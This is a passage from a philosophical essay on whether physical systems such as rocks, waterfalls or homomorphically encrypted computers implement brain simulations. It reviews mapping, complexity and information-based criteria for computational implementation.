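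How much a match proves also depends on its level of detail. Suppose the alien computer matched the rock atom for atom, with the same forces between the atoms. Larger-scale states are groups of states of the atoms, so the rock would implement anything the computer implemented, under a corresponding encoding. But this computer would have to behave exactly like a lump of quartz, which brings us back to the duplicate on the alien's desk. A match in average temperature is much easier to find, since many computers warm up by a few degrees in the morning, but it lets us transfer only facts about average temperature from the computer to the rock.

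A chain of matches also preserves only the relations that every match in it preserves. If the match between the rock and the computer preserves only the order of events, and the match between the computer and the simulation preserves both the order and which events cause which, the two matches together preserve only the order.

The direction of a many-to-one mapping also matters. A rock and a laptop both implement the automaton with one state, but it doesn't follow that the rock implements whatever program the laptop is running. The mapping from the laptop to the one-state automaton discards the program, and going from that automaton to the rock doesn't recover it.

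The right level of description may depend on the purpose. Jack Mallah, a medical physicist who has proposed criteria for implementation, suggests that different criteria may be useful for different questions, such as what information processing an analog machine could do, or whether a computer is similar enough to a conscious system to have similar consciousness. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help the alien-computer argument, which must use the same criterion for the rock and the computer.

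### Computers that don't match each other

Two computers can run the same brain simulation even if their hardware isn't isomorphic. One might have a single fast processor that updates the simulated neurons in turn, and the other a small processor for each neuron, all updating together. The machines would differ in their number of parts, their wiring and the order of their physical events, and would match only at the level of the simulated neurons, where each maps onto the same abstract machine. Students to whom Lanier presented his argument went further, saying it would make no difference to them whether their software selves ran on vacuum tubes or on mechanically linked Lego blocks.

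So we can't dismiss the rock just because it is nothing like a laptop. Even if no computer built on Earth were isomorphic to it, the rock might still run the simulation in its own way. Pober and Schwitzgebel similarly argue, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, that conscious experience can arise in various physical media, and that critics who stress our biology focus too narrowly on humanlike consciousness. Alien life forms, for example, might have experiences very different from ours. If so, failing to match a human brain simulation wouldn't prove that a rock has no experience, though it would remove this particular reason for thinking that it does.

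Papaioannou thought that if computations can be conscious, the only way to keep conscious ones out of rocks is to restrict them to particular hardware and programming languages. Meeker asked why the criterion couldn't be something subtler about the computation itself. Chalmers's conditions for implementing a CSA are of this kind. They allow the regions to be made of silicon, Lego or quartz, as long as each one responds to the others as the rules require. An alien computer would have to meet the same conditions, although a human engineer might have great trouble identifying the relevant regions.

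## Whether an outsider could tell what an alien computer is computing

The aliens who built a computer would know what it was computing, but an outsider would have to work it out, and Mike Johnson argues that there might be no right answer to find. Johnson belongs to the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for mathematical descriptions of experience. In 2017 he criticised the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that studied how to prevent suffering, for treating suffering as a kind of computation. He gives the example of shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived reading of the kernels' movements, the bag has simulated someone's torture, and under other readings it hasn't. Johnson thinks a computational view gives no clear answer to whether the person shaking the bag tortured anyone, because nobody has a principled way to derive from the physics which computation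 a system performs.

Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of the Berlin group, had already conceded much of this. He wrote that physics is objective but computations are fictional and depend on an observer. Johnson replies that, if so, Tomasik can't ask which computations are painful.

The popcorn is a poor example, because its interpretation covers only the sequence of states in a single run. But Johnson also cites Gordon McCabe, who made a similar point about ordinary computers in 2004. The bits in a computer's memory stand for numbers only under a numerical interpretation, and many such interpretations are possible. This problem applies even to a laptop running a brain simulation, which has all the causal structure that the popcorn lacks. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) renews the objection, arguing that computational functionalism misunderstands how physics relates to information.

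### An alien in the basement

Euan McLean's version also uses a real computer. He imagines scanning your brain in minute physical detail and loading the scan onto a cluster of processors in his basement. One program calculates how the brain's physical state changes, and another turns the results into a video of what you are seeing. An alien then arrives who knows all of physics, understands consciousness completely, and has perfect measuring instruments, but knows nothing about human technology. McLean lets the alien examine the processors, but not the program that makes the video, and asks what experience, if any, the processors are producing.

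Suppose the alien measures the charge on every transistor and writes down a 1 or a 0. It still has to find out which digits belong to the same number, which end of the number comes first, and what format the number is in. It also needs to know which part of the simulated brain each number describes, in what units, and whether the programmer counted an electron's charge as negative. McLean thinks the alien could easily decide that the cluster was simulating the weather or a collision between galaxies. It might even ignore the charges and study the pattern of heat across the chips.

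McLean contrasts this with experience. In his example, two philosophers, René and Daniel, scan your brain and use different mappings to predict what you are experiencing. If their predictions conflict, he says, at least one is wrong, because there is a fact about what you are experiencing. He concludes that consciousness can't be computation, because the computation a system performs, unlike its experience, depends on interpretation.

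Steven Byrnes, who discussed the argument with McLean online, distinguishes what is true from what an outsider can find out. A number with a trillion digits has definite prime factors even if finding them would take more computing power than the universe contains. McLean answers that the obstacle isn't practical, and gives his alien unlimited computing power. Byrnes replies that the alien could then list every possible encoding and spend a trillion years examining each. But McLean worries that several encodings might fit equally well.

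Suppose the alien sees a circuit that adds four-digit binary numbers turn 0011 and 0001 into 0100. If the last digit is the ones place, 3 and 1 have given 4. If the first digit is the ones place, 12 and 8 have given 2, which isn't addition. The alien can therefore work out which end comes first, at least if it expects an adder. But if it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the inputs become 1100 and 1110 and the output 1011, so 12 and 14 have given 11. A circuit would give this result if it added its inputs, added one more, and subtracted 16 when the total was too large for four digits. Both readings work for every input, and nothing in the circuit shows which one its designers intended.

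It may not matter that several readings survive, because, as another person in the discussion pointed out, two readings can differ without implying different experiences. McLean accepts this, but says there is still a problem if one surviving reading describes the brain of someone thinking about the Roman Empire and another describes the brain of someone eating a sandwich. So we need to know how different the surviving readings can be.

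### Relabelling

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate two things that philosophers had usually run together. One is how to group a system's physical states, and the other is what to call the groups. The swap of 0 and 1 in the adder changes only what we call the groups. An even simpler case is a gate that sends out a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high:

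| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is AND, and the fourth is OR, which gives 1 if either input is 1. The two voltage columns stay the same under either reading. Relabelling also works on continuous quantities. Sliding one ruler along another adds two lengths, but the marks on a slide rule follow a logarithmic scale, so the user reads off a product.

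If experience depends on causal structure, as Chalmers thinks, relabelling a device doesn't change any experience it has. The AND gate and the OR gate are the same device, with the same causal structure under either label. The same goes for McLean's units and for the sign of the electron's charge. If René and Daniel differ only in their labels, they should predict the same experience.

Someone who thinks that computation depends on what the states represent will also want to explain what gives the states their meaning. For a laptop, one can say that the user decides. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that this doesn't work for experience, because I could then change whether you are conscious by interpreting your states differently. It would also explain one person's point of view by appeal to another's, which would need explaining in turn.

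### Regrouping

Regrouping is more serious because it can reveal a different structure in the same machine. Shagrir describes two devices, P and S, that distinguish three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5).

| Input voltages, in either order | Output of P | Output of S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low, low | low | low |
| low, middle | middle | low |
| low, high | middle | low |
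| middle, middle | middle | middle |
| middle, high | middle | middle |
| high, high | high | high |

If only a high voltage counts as 1, devices S and P are both AND gates. If a middle voltage also counts as 1, S is still an AND gate but P is an OR gate.

P by itself proves little, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 can also turn AND into OR. A row of P devices is a row of ANDs under one grouping and a row of ORs under the other, and these have the same structure. So Shagrir connects the devices in the order S, P, S, P. If each device after the first combines the previous output with one new input, the chain has five inputs, which can take 32 combinations of 0s and 1s. Under the first grouping the chain is four ANDs, and its output is 1 for one of the 32 combinations. Under the second it is AND, OR, AND, OR, and its output is 1 for 21 of them. Swapping 0 and 1 could change the count from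 1 to 31 but not to 21, so the two computations differ by more than their labels.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a single gate that shows the same thing. Under one grouping it is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 for two of the four input combinations, and under another it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 for three of them, so relabelling cannot turn one into the other.

Not every grouping works, though. Their device has three voltage ranges, and one could group the highest with the lowest and leave the middle one separate. Two high inputs give a middle output, while one high and one low input give a high output. Under this grouping, both pairs of inputs would have the same labels but their outputs would have different ones, so the input labels don't determine the output label.

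Shagrir claims that with enough gates of this sort, engineers could build a machine that implements the automaton for a mind and, at the same time, another automaton just as complex. The machine could even implement the same mind twice in different states, so that one mind might see a red wall while the other saw a blue one. If both inputs to S are 3 volts, for example, one reading is 0, 0 → 0 and the other is 1, 1 → 1.

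Shagrir's construction needs a repair, because circuits also need a gate that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and no device can do this under both of his groupings. A middle voltage counts as 0 under one grouping, which requires a high output, and as 1 under the other, which requires a low output. His attempt at a gate that is XOR under one grouping and NAND (AND with its output reversed) under the other fails for a related reason. When both inputs are in the middle range, its output counts as 1 where NAND requires 0.

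With four voltage levels, numbered 0 to 3, one reading can count levels 2 and 3 as 1, and the other can count levels 1 and 3 as 1. Each level then stands for a different pair of bits, one from each reading, so an engineer can make a gate compute any logical function under the first reading and any other under the second. But this is really two circuits sharing the same wires, which makes it less surprising that they can carry out two computations.

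### Several computations at once

Chalmers accepts that one lump of matter can have more than one mind. His example, which Shagrir quotes, is a powerful computer that runs two complex AI programs at once. Shagrir finds such cases more troubling than Chalmers does, because if only one of the two computations controls a robot's arm, the other mind will have no effect on the robot's behaviour and will be badly mistaken about its own situation.

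The arm's movement doesn't always settle which computation is the real one. If the arm moves whenever the voltage is above 2.5, the grouping that counts middle voltages as 1 seems to be right. But Shagrir imagines a different arm that moves a little for a middle voltage and a lot for a high one. We can then count any movement as 1, or only a large movement, and both groupings fit again.

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that neither a system's own physical states nor its interaction with its surroundings can single out one computation. They start from Putnam's labelling and point out that the same sequence of eight states can be labelled 10101010 or 11110000. Their "multiple-computations theorem" is the more modest claim that some sufficiently complex systems carry out more than one computation during the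 same process, even on stricter accounts of implementation.

Hemmo and Shenker base their explanation on statistical mechanics, which relates the exact states of particles to large-scale properties such as temperature. A system's exact state belongs to many groups of states at once. Measuring volume picks out one group and measuring voltage picks out another, and both are equally real. People notice only the groups that their senses and instruments respond to. Hemmo and Shenker think that appealing to the system's surroundings to settle the grouping leads to a regress, because something would then have to single out a grouping of the surroundings. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023), Stoica also argues that different conventions give different computations and that all of them happen in a single run.

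Hemmo and Shenker conclude that physics can single out a computation only if each kind of mental state is identical to a particular kind of physical state, and they accept this identity. Percy notes that their view identifies the mind with physical properties that brain science has yet to discover, rather than with a computation. It also implies that a silicon computer could not have a mind like ours unless it shared those properties.

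This is hard to accept, and the modest theorem doesn't require anyone to accept it. The theorem shows that a system can carry out several computations, but not that an observer decides which. Shagrir's chain responds to its inputs in both of the ways he describes, whether or not anyone observes it. If both structures were complex enough for a mind, the same machine could have two minds, and René and Daniel could each be right about a different one.

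Hemmo and Shenker object that each of us seems to have just one mind. But a second mind in the same brain would also seem to itself to be the only one, and Shagrir grants that neither need be aware of the other. When someone suggested this to McLean, he said he had no good answer, except that it is unintuitive and goes against Occam's razor. Nobody has found the structure for a second mind in a brain, either. Shagrir's machines have two structures because he designed them that way, and he says an arbitrary object is very unlikely to implement even one automaton complicated enough for a mind.

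For practical purposes, scientists can often choose among computational descriptions. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out a computational one. However, the description that best explains a person's behaviour might leave out a mind that has no effect on that behaviour.

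An outsider also has to choose where the system ends. Percy imagines a blind person who types a mathematical question into a laptop. The laptop displays the question on its screen, and a robot reads it, works out the answer and says it aloud. The laptop performs one computation, and the laptop and robot together perform a longer one. Counting both as computing systems causes no problem for arithmetic, but anyone who thinks that computations produce minds needs to explain why only one of these systems has a mind, or accept that each could have one.

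### Working on encrypted data

An outsider might also fail because someone has deliberately hidden the computation. A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry first achieved, lets a computer work on data while it stays encrypted.

In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach use a simplified encryption scheme that can be done by hand. The key is a secret prime number, and to encrypt a 0 or a 1, one adds a multiple of the key. With 7 as the key, 15 can stand for 1, because it is 1 + 14, and 21 can stand for 0. Dividing by 7 and keeping the remainder recovers the original digit.

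Multiplying the encrypted numbers calculates AND. For 1 AND 0, 15 × 21 is 315, which 7 divides exactly, so the remainder is 0, as it should be. For 1 AND 1, 15 × 15 is 225, which leaves a remainder of 1. Subtracting an encrypted number from 1 turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit, and whoever does the arithmetic never needs to know that the key is 7. This version isn't secure, because every encrypted 0 is a multiple of the key and a spy could find the key by comparing a few of them. Gentry's scheme avoids this weakness but uses more complicated arithmetic.

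A mailing-list post, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, describes how to run a brain simulation in encrypted form. The simulation's owner rewrites it as a long series of additions and multiplications, then replaces each one with its encrypted version. Someone else can then use the encrypted file to compute a year of brain activity without learning anything about that activity, and send back a result that only the owner can decrypt.

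The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with asking what happens if the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer seems to be turning meaningless strings of digits into other meaningless strings. Aaronson asks whether it might still be producing your consciousness. Byrnes thinks a case like this makes McLean's point more cleanly than the alien does. He imagines that somebody long ago deleted every copy of a simulation's 100,000-bit key. Byrnes thinks the simulation could still contain a conscious mind, even though nobody could ever find out whether it did.

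### Moving the key away

Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, defends a similar conclusion. She first assumes that an ordinary computer running a brain simulation can be conscious. Encrypting the simulation shouldn't change this if the key is beside the computer, because the encryption is then just another layer of software. Suppose a company employs simulated people and encrypts them while they work. It would be strange if they did all the same work, perhaps including writing essays on consciousness, without experiencing anything.

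Next, Taylor moves the key one centimetre further away, which surely makes no difference, and repeats this until the key is a light-year away. Then somebody destroys the key. If this ended the experience, an event a light-year away would have changed a mind without changing anything in the computer. And if somebody later guessed the key, the experience would presumably have to come back.

The computer does exactly the same thing wherever the key is, so anyone who thinks experience depends on what the computer does should also think the key is irrelevant. Taylor therefore hardly needs to argue by many tiny steps. Arguments of that kind can mislead, since removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

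McLean has a similar intuition about his own cluster, but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines losing the program that turns the cluster's results into a video, and finds it implausible that an experience could depend on software somewhere else. But he also thinks that a simulation needs someone to interpret it, and that the cluster represents a brain only because of such software. So he infers that the experience can't consist in the computation. Taylor thinks a simulation only needs to run, and would say that the computation carries on without the program.

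Taylor also concludes that if the encryption is good enough, no computer that obeys the laws of physics could work out in a reasonable time what the hidden mind is thinking, even from a complete description of the machine. Yet the mind itself knows what it is thinking. She sees three possibilities. Even a complete account of reality might not let anyone work out efficiently what every mind is experiencing. Reality might have more computing power than physics allows, for example if our universe were a simulation running in a more powerful one. Or reality might contain information that physics leaves out. Taylor finds the first the least intuitive, and points out that either of the others would make strict physicalism false.

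One reader objected that the same reasoning would apply to rainbows. The state of the air and the light determines what a rainbow looks like, but calculating its appearance from the particles' positions might be hopelessly difficult, and nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor replied that nobody knows whether the rainbow calculation is difficult in the way breaking a good code is.

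The reader seems to be right about the main point. Physics can determine something without making it easy to calculate, as Byrnes's trillion-digit number also shows. Taylor worries that if an experience is hard to compute, something must be doing the hard computation. But the machine runs the brain simulation at the normal pace, plus the extra work of encryption, and the hidden mind doesn't have to break the code. Only an outsider who wants to read the simulation has to do the enormous calculation.

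Encryption also hides the clues an outsider would normally use. Someone studying an ordinary simulation could look for the signals that stand for sights and sounds, or notice that the brain was in similar states at two different times. Another reader pointed out that in an encrypted simulation, those signals and states look like random digits too. A third reader suggested sending in an observer. Some encryption schemes have a public key that lets anyone encrypt new data, so a simulated scientist could be added to the encrypted world to study the mind there. But her report would be encrypted, so nobody outside could read it.

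### Two messages in one run

Wegloop and Vach use their toy scheme to argue that nobody can simulate a particular experience at all. They choose encrypted numbers that make sense under two keys, 3 and 5:

| Encrypted number | Digit with key 3 | Digit with key 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which leaves a remainder of 1 with key 3 and 0 with key 5. The same multiplication is therefore 1 AND 1 = 1 under key 3 and 0 AND 1 = 0 under key 5. Wegloop and Vach also put nine encrypted digits through a larger circuit and get −1,223,600,000, which again stands for 1 with key 3 and 0 with key 5. A simulated person could therefore be answering a question under one key and watching a cat play with yarn under the other, in the same run. Wegloop and Vach argue that if a simulation has the experience its behaviour suggests,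 this run has two incompatible experiences, which is a contradiction.

The contradiction disappears if the run contains two minds. The four numbers in the table play the same role as the four voltage levels in the repaired version of Shagrir's machine. Replacing 10 with 15 changes the digit for key 3 and leaves the digit for key 5 alone, so the machine keeps track of two independent sets of digits.

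Wegloop and Vach consider this answer but think it implies that experiences are everywhere, because one could also read a simulation into a shaking box of sand. They pick out grains whose positions happen to encode the right input at the start and the right output later. This matches only the input and output of a single run, which is even less than Putnam's labelling matches.

The encrypted machine comes much closer than the sand or a rock to having the simulation's causal structure. If someone changes an encrypted 1 to an encrypted 0, all the later results change as the simulation requires, even though nobody can read them. Each encrypted digit can have its own place in memory, so the machine can also meet Chalmers's region condition.

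The keys also differ in length. In Lanier's search for a computer that reads rainfall as a brain's program, flipping the right digits can turn any string into any other string of the same length. Cryptographers call this method the one-time pad. Its key is as long as the message, so someone who chooses the key afterwards can extract any message of that length. A 100,000-bit key can't do this for a simulation that fills a petabyte of memory, because there are only 2^(100,000) such keys and the memory has 2^(8 × 10¹⁵) possible contents. An alien with unlimited computing power could try every key, but it would be an astonishing coincidence if two of them revealed different working brains, unless somebody had planned it as Wegloop and Vach did.

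The owner can also choose the key before the simulation starts and use it to read every later step. Decrypting a step takes far less work than simulating it, and some proposed tests for whether a system really implements a computation rely on this kind of difference. Labeling the states of Putnam's rock takes no less work than running the simulation, because the labels have to come from a run somewhere else.

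## Limits on how physical states may be labelled

One objection to treating a rock as a brain simulation is that the labels for its states come from a simulation run elsewhere. Several authors have tried to turn this objection into a rule about which labels count. A good rule would exclude the rock but keep laptops and brains. It would also depend only on facts about the system, so that nobody could give a rock a mind by describing it differently.

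### Playing chess with a waterfall

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a way to label the states of Niagara Falls so that the waterfall plays chess. The laws of physics take each possible initial state to a final state, and if the laws are reversible, different initial states lead to different final states. We can therefore label each initial state with a chess position, and its final state with a good move in that position.

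Aaronson argues that anyone who tried to use a waterfall to choose chess moves would need one procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and another for turning the final state into a move. Computer scientists call this a reduction, and it is useful only if the translating takes less work than solving the original problem. Aaronson thinks that any translation for the waterfall would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs about as much time and memory. He doesn't prove this, and says that being sure would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls.

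The same test separates a rock from a computer running a brain simulation. The simplified brain has 50 billion neurons with 5,000 connections each. If each step represents a millisecond, simulating a minute means processing 250 trillion signals 60,000 times, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Someone with a computer that has just simulated that minute can read off the final values of the 50 billion neurons, which takes about 300 million times fewer operations. A rock doesn't reduce the work, because they would still have to run the simulation to find out what the rock's final state is supposed to mean.

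Aaronson argues that every computational problem assumes some way of writing its inputs and outputs. This is his reply to the possible objection that the argument above depends on a convenient description of the waterfall's states. Finding the prime factors of 1,591 takes some work, but not if the number is written as 37 × 43. Similarly, a description of the waterfall that already contained the chess moves would describe more than a waterfall.

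Computer scientists faced a similar difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time. They looked for a problem into which all the others can be translated. But if the translating program may also take a reasonable amount of time, every problem qualifies, because the program can solve the original problem without using the other one. They therefore restrict the program, for example by giving it very little working memory. Aaronson concludes that calling a chess computation equivalent to a waterfall computation is meaningful only if a device too weak to solve either problem can do the translating.

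This rule is of little use for easy computations. Reading an AND gate's inputs and output takes about as much work as calculating AND, so access to a working gate saves almost nothing. The theory behind the rule also concerns how quickly problems get harder as they get bigger, whereas ordinary chess and a particular brain simulation have a fixed size. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on a normal board would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but strictly speaking, any fixed number of steps counts as easy under the theory. He replies that conclusions about growing problems usually hold for the sizes people care about. For the brain simulation, we can also compare the actual numbers, as above.

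### Replacing the rock with a list of integers

In *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, David Manheim replaces the rock with the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and pairs each integer with the state of a Turing machine at that step. By Putnam's standard, the list of integers implements the machine, although the integers only number its steps.

Manheim's argument is related to one by Paul Almond, who claimed that under a complex enough interpretation, even a single electron could count as running any algorithm. Brian Tomasik doubted this, because an implementation normally needs a different physical state for each state of the computation. His objection doesn't apply to the integers, because there is a different integer for every step.

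Putnam's labelling requires only that the rock's states be different and come in a certain order. Integers meet both conditions, even though they don't change as a rock does. The clock and dial in Chalmers's repair require more, because a clock physically advances from one state to the next. Manheim's example therefore works better against Putnam's original labelling than against Chalmers's repair.

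Manheim considers the worry that his argument proves too much, because perhaps nobody can construct any mapping without doing the computation first. He answers that useful reductions are counterexamples. For example, someone had to calculate logarithms to place the marks on a slide rule, but two scales with 100 marks each can then handle 10,000 pairs of numbers. In Putnam's labelling, by contrast, the label for each time interval describes only one step of one run.

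Manheim also claims that mapping Turing machines to integers would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. When readers questioned Manheim's claim, he replied that someone has to work out the mapping in advance. This would take forever for a machine that never stops, and excluding such machines requires knowing which ones they are.

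This step fails because labelling a rock doesn't require predicting whether a program will stop. To label a rock with the first billion steps of a program, we run the program for a billion steps and write down its states, whether or not it would have stopped later. A simulation of one day of brain activity also has a fixed length. Even an endless run needs only a simple rule. To find the label for the number N, we run the program for N steps and write down its state, or "stopped" if it has already finished.

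Manheim's main objection, that somebody has to do the computation elsewhere, doesn't depend on the halting problem. But on the simple mapping account, it doesn't matter how people find a mapping, so a stronger objection would be about a property of the mapping itself, such as how long its description has to be.

### The length of the shortest mapping

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, since there is usually no shorter way to print them than to list them. The complexity of a string *x* given another string *y*, written K(*x* | *y*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it receives *y* as input.

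A reader of Manheim's essay suggested using this to test whether a sandstorm has the experience of someone meditating. We record one second of the meditator's nervous system as a string of digits, record the swirling sand as another, and calculate:

> K(brain | sand) ÷ K(brain)

A result close to 0 means that the record of the sand supplies nearly everything needed to print the record of the brain. The reader expected a result close to 1, which would mean that the sand is almost no help.

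We can make a rough estimate for the simulated brain. At 400 gigabytes per step, the trace for one simulated minute takes up 24 petabytes. A program can print this trace without storing it, by running the simulation. It then needs mainly the wiring, which takes up about three petabytes if each connection requires 64 bits for its strength and 36 bits to identify a neuron. If the program is given a complete record of a computer that ran the simulation, it needs only the location and format of each neuron's value in the computer. If these take a million bits, the ratio is about 1 in 25 billion. If the program is given the record of a rock instead, it still needs the three petabytes, and the ratio is about 1.

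These three petabytes are only an upper limit on the trace's Kolmogorov complexity. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and a shorter program might print the same trace. For instance, if the universe has simple laws and began in a simple state, a program that simulated the whole universe and printed the activity of one brain might be shorter, though it would be far too slow to be practical.

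Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time, so the test can pass a system that has never run the simulation. Suppose a disk contains the simulation program and its starting state, but nobody has ever run the program. The ratio for this disk is close to 0, because a short translator can read the disk and run the simulation itself. To exclude the disk, we need to limit the translator's running time as well as its length, which brings back a test like Aaronson's. Even with this limit, a disk with a recording of the whole run would still pass.

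| Object | Is there a short translator? | Is there a fast translator? | Would it respond correctly if a neuron's state were different? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer running the simulation | yes | yes | yes |
| Disk with a recording of the run | yes | yes | no |
| Disk with the program, never run | yes | no | no |
| Rock | no | only with a complete table of labels | no reason to think so |

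Limits on length and speed therefore can't replace the requirement about counterfactual transitions. But they add to it, because a clock and a dial can get all the transitions between whole states right even though their labels still have to come from the simulation.

A more basic problem is that a program's length depends on its language. For any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of the same string differ by at most a fixed amount, about the length of a program that translates between them. For ordinary programming languages, this amount is tiny compared with three petabytes. But somebody could design a language with the brain trace built in, where one symbol means "label the rock's states with this brain trace". The mapping for the rock would then be one symbol long.

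This looks like cheating, because the designer has only moved the three petabytes into the language, but the mathematics alone doesn't single out a correct language. The sandstorm test raises a similar worry. It requires records that humans can easily interpret, and the reader who proposed it couldn't see how to define "easily interpret" without relying on a conscious being. We could insist on a language whose basic terms refer to physical quantities such as charge and distance, but then we would need to decide which quantities are basic enough.

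In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine a method for finding out which algorithm an artificial neural network uses. A researcher maps the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables, replaces the part that stands for one variable with its value from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues prove that if nothing limits how complicated the mapping can be, any algorithm matches any network under this test, provided that the network already solves the task and meets four other conditions. They also tested networks whose connection strengths were still random, using a second, trained network as the mapping. A small random network gave the required output in over 80% of tests on a task about comparing pairs of items, and random language models did so in 100% of tests on a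 task about who receives something in a sentence. However, the mapping failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training. This suggests also testing whether the labels work in cases that weren't used to choose them.

### Giving each interpretation a weight

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives each interpretation of a physical system a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, instead of sorting interpretations into correct and incorrect ones. To work out how much the system matters morally, he multiplies the moral value of each computation by the weight of the interpretation under which the system performs it, and adds up the results. As one option, he suggests making the weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the complexity of the interpretation in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.

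Under this rule, a rock hardly counts as a brain simulation. The mapping needs about 25 quadrillion bits, and each bit halves the weight given to the rock as a simulation. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a separate rock, their combined weight would offset only 266 of those bits.

Tomasik points out that the rule strongly favours simple computations. For example, any object implements an automaton that changes state once, if we call all its physical states before noon the first state and all those after noon the second. This interpretation is very short, so it gets a high weight. Each such computation may have almost no moral value, but there are far more of them than there are brains. Tomasik considers accepting that simple physical processes matter more in total than brains do. Most people would probably see that conclusion as a reason to change the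 rule.

He also tries treating a computation as a hypothesis about the system, judged like a scientific theory by how simple it is and how well it predicts what happens. But if the system runs for long enough, the best hypothesis might be the laws of physics, which describe every particle. This would not solve his original problem, because he wanted a higher-level description that applies to both brains and computers.

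Almond had also proposed measuring how strongly a system implements an algorithm. He argued that any sharp limit on the length of the interpreting program would be arbitrary. Suppose a program of 10²¹ bits could find a mind in a physical system. It would be strange if the mind stopped existing because finding it took one more bit. Almond thought that a mind exists to a lesser degree if it is harder to find, because a smaller proportion of all possible interpreting programs would find it.

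Tomasik has no difficulty with degrees of consciousness, because he thinks consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems, and that there is no further fact about whether they have it. He compares this with how any large block of wood contains the shape of a table if we ignore the rest of the block, but we only use the word "table" for objects that the description suits better. The view is consistent, but it is less help to someone who thinks that a rock either feels pain or doesn't, since it is hard to understand what it would mean for a pain to exist to a very small degree. Such a person could treat the weight as a probability that the pain exists, but would then need a reason to think that shorter interpretations are more likely to pick out real pains.

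### Natural states and uniform mechanisms

One could also exclude the rock by allowing only natural physical states, such as being at 20 degrees. Chalmers declined to dismiss Putnam's sets of states as unnatural, and the way computers store data gives some support for that decision. If a computer stores a neuron's voltage as a 64-bit number, about half of the 2⁶⁴ patterns might count as "above the threshold", and the operating system might keep the number in a different place each time the program runs. The physical states that count as "above the threshold" would then look like a very odd collection to a physicist who knew nothing about the program.

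Naturalness could instead be a matter of degree, as Tomasik and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggest. Tomasik mentions the idea that a brain represents a quantity more naturally than a digital computer does, because a neuron can fire faster to represent a larger amount. A rule that gave much weight to this difference would make it harder for a computer to have a mind, whatever program it ran. People who accept computational sufficiency would want a reason to adopt such a rule.

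Chalmers's suggestion that a single uniform mechanism should underlie each transition is promising, but uniformity is hard to define. Real processors use small lookup tables to speed up some calculations, and a brain isn't uniform either, because its connections have many different strengths. A better criterion may be how many cases a mechanism covers compared with how much we need to specify. About 5,000 numbers are enough to make a simulated neuron with 5,000 incoming connections respond correctly to all 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations of pulses, whereas a list of labels needs a separate entry for each combination. This criterion is close to a limit on description length, but it applies to how each part works, so it also covers counterfactual transitions.

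### Matching the amount of information

In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini call their theory the robust mapping account. Its main requirement is physical-computational equivalence, meaning that the physical states carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states they stand for. As Kersten explains, they also require that the mapping cover the relevant states and that every transition in the computation correspond to a lawful physical change. A description that meets all these conditions is robust, and one that lacks the equivalence is weak. A robust description is also strong if somebody could use the system to compute.

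According to Kersten, they argue that a construction like Chalmers's clock and dial gives only a weak description. The simulated neuron with the states D, 0, 1, 2 and F suggests why. Both D and F lead to 0, so we can't tell from the label 0 which state came before. But different physical states of the rock are labelled 0, and we can tell from these that the previous label was D if the dial and clock are both at 2, or F if the dial is at 1 and the clock is at 5. The rock's physical state therefore carries more information about the computation than the label does.

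This is an attractive way to exclude the clock because it doesn't depend on how anyone found the labels or how long they take to write down. However, real computers also carry traces of their past. A chip that has just changed from D to 0 might have the same voltages as one that has changed from F to 0, but the heat in the surrounding material would differ slightly. If every physical difference counted, the chip would be excluded too. So the account depends heavily on which physical differences count, and a defender has to choose them without assuming that chips compute and rocks don't.

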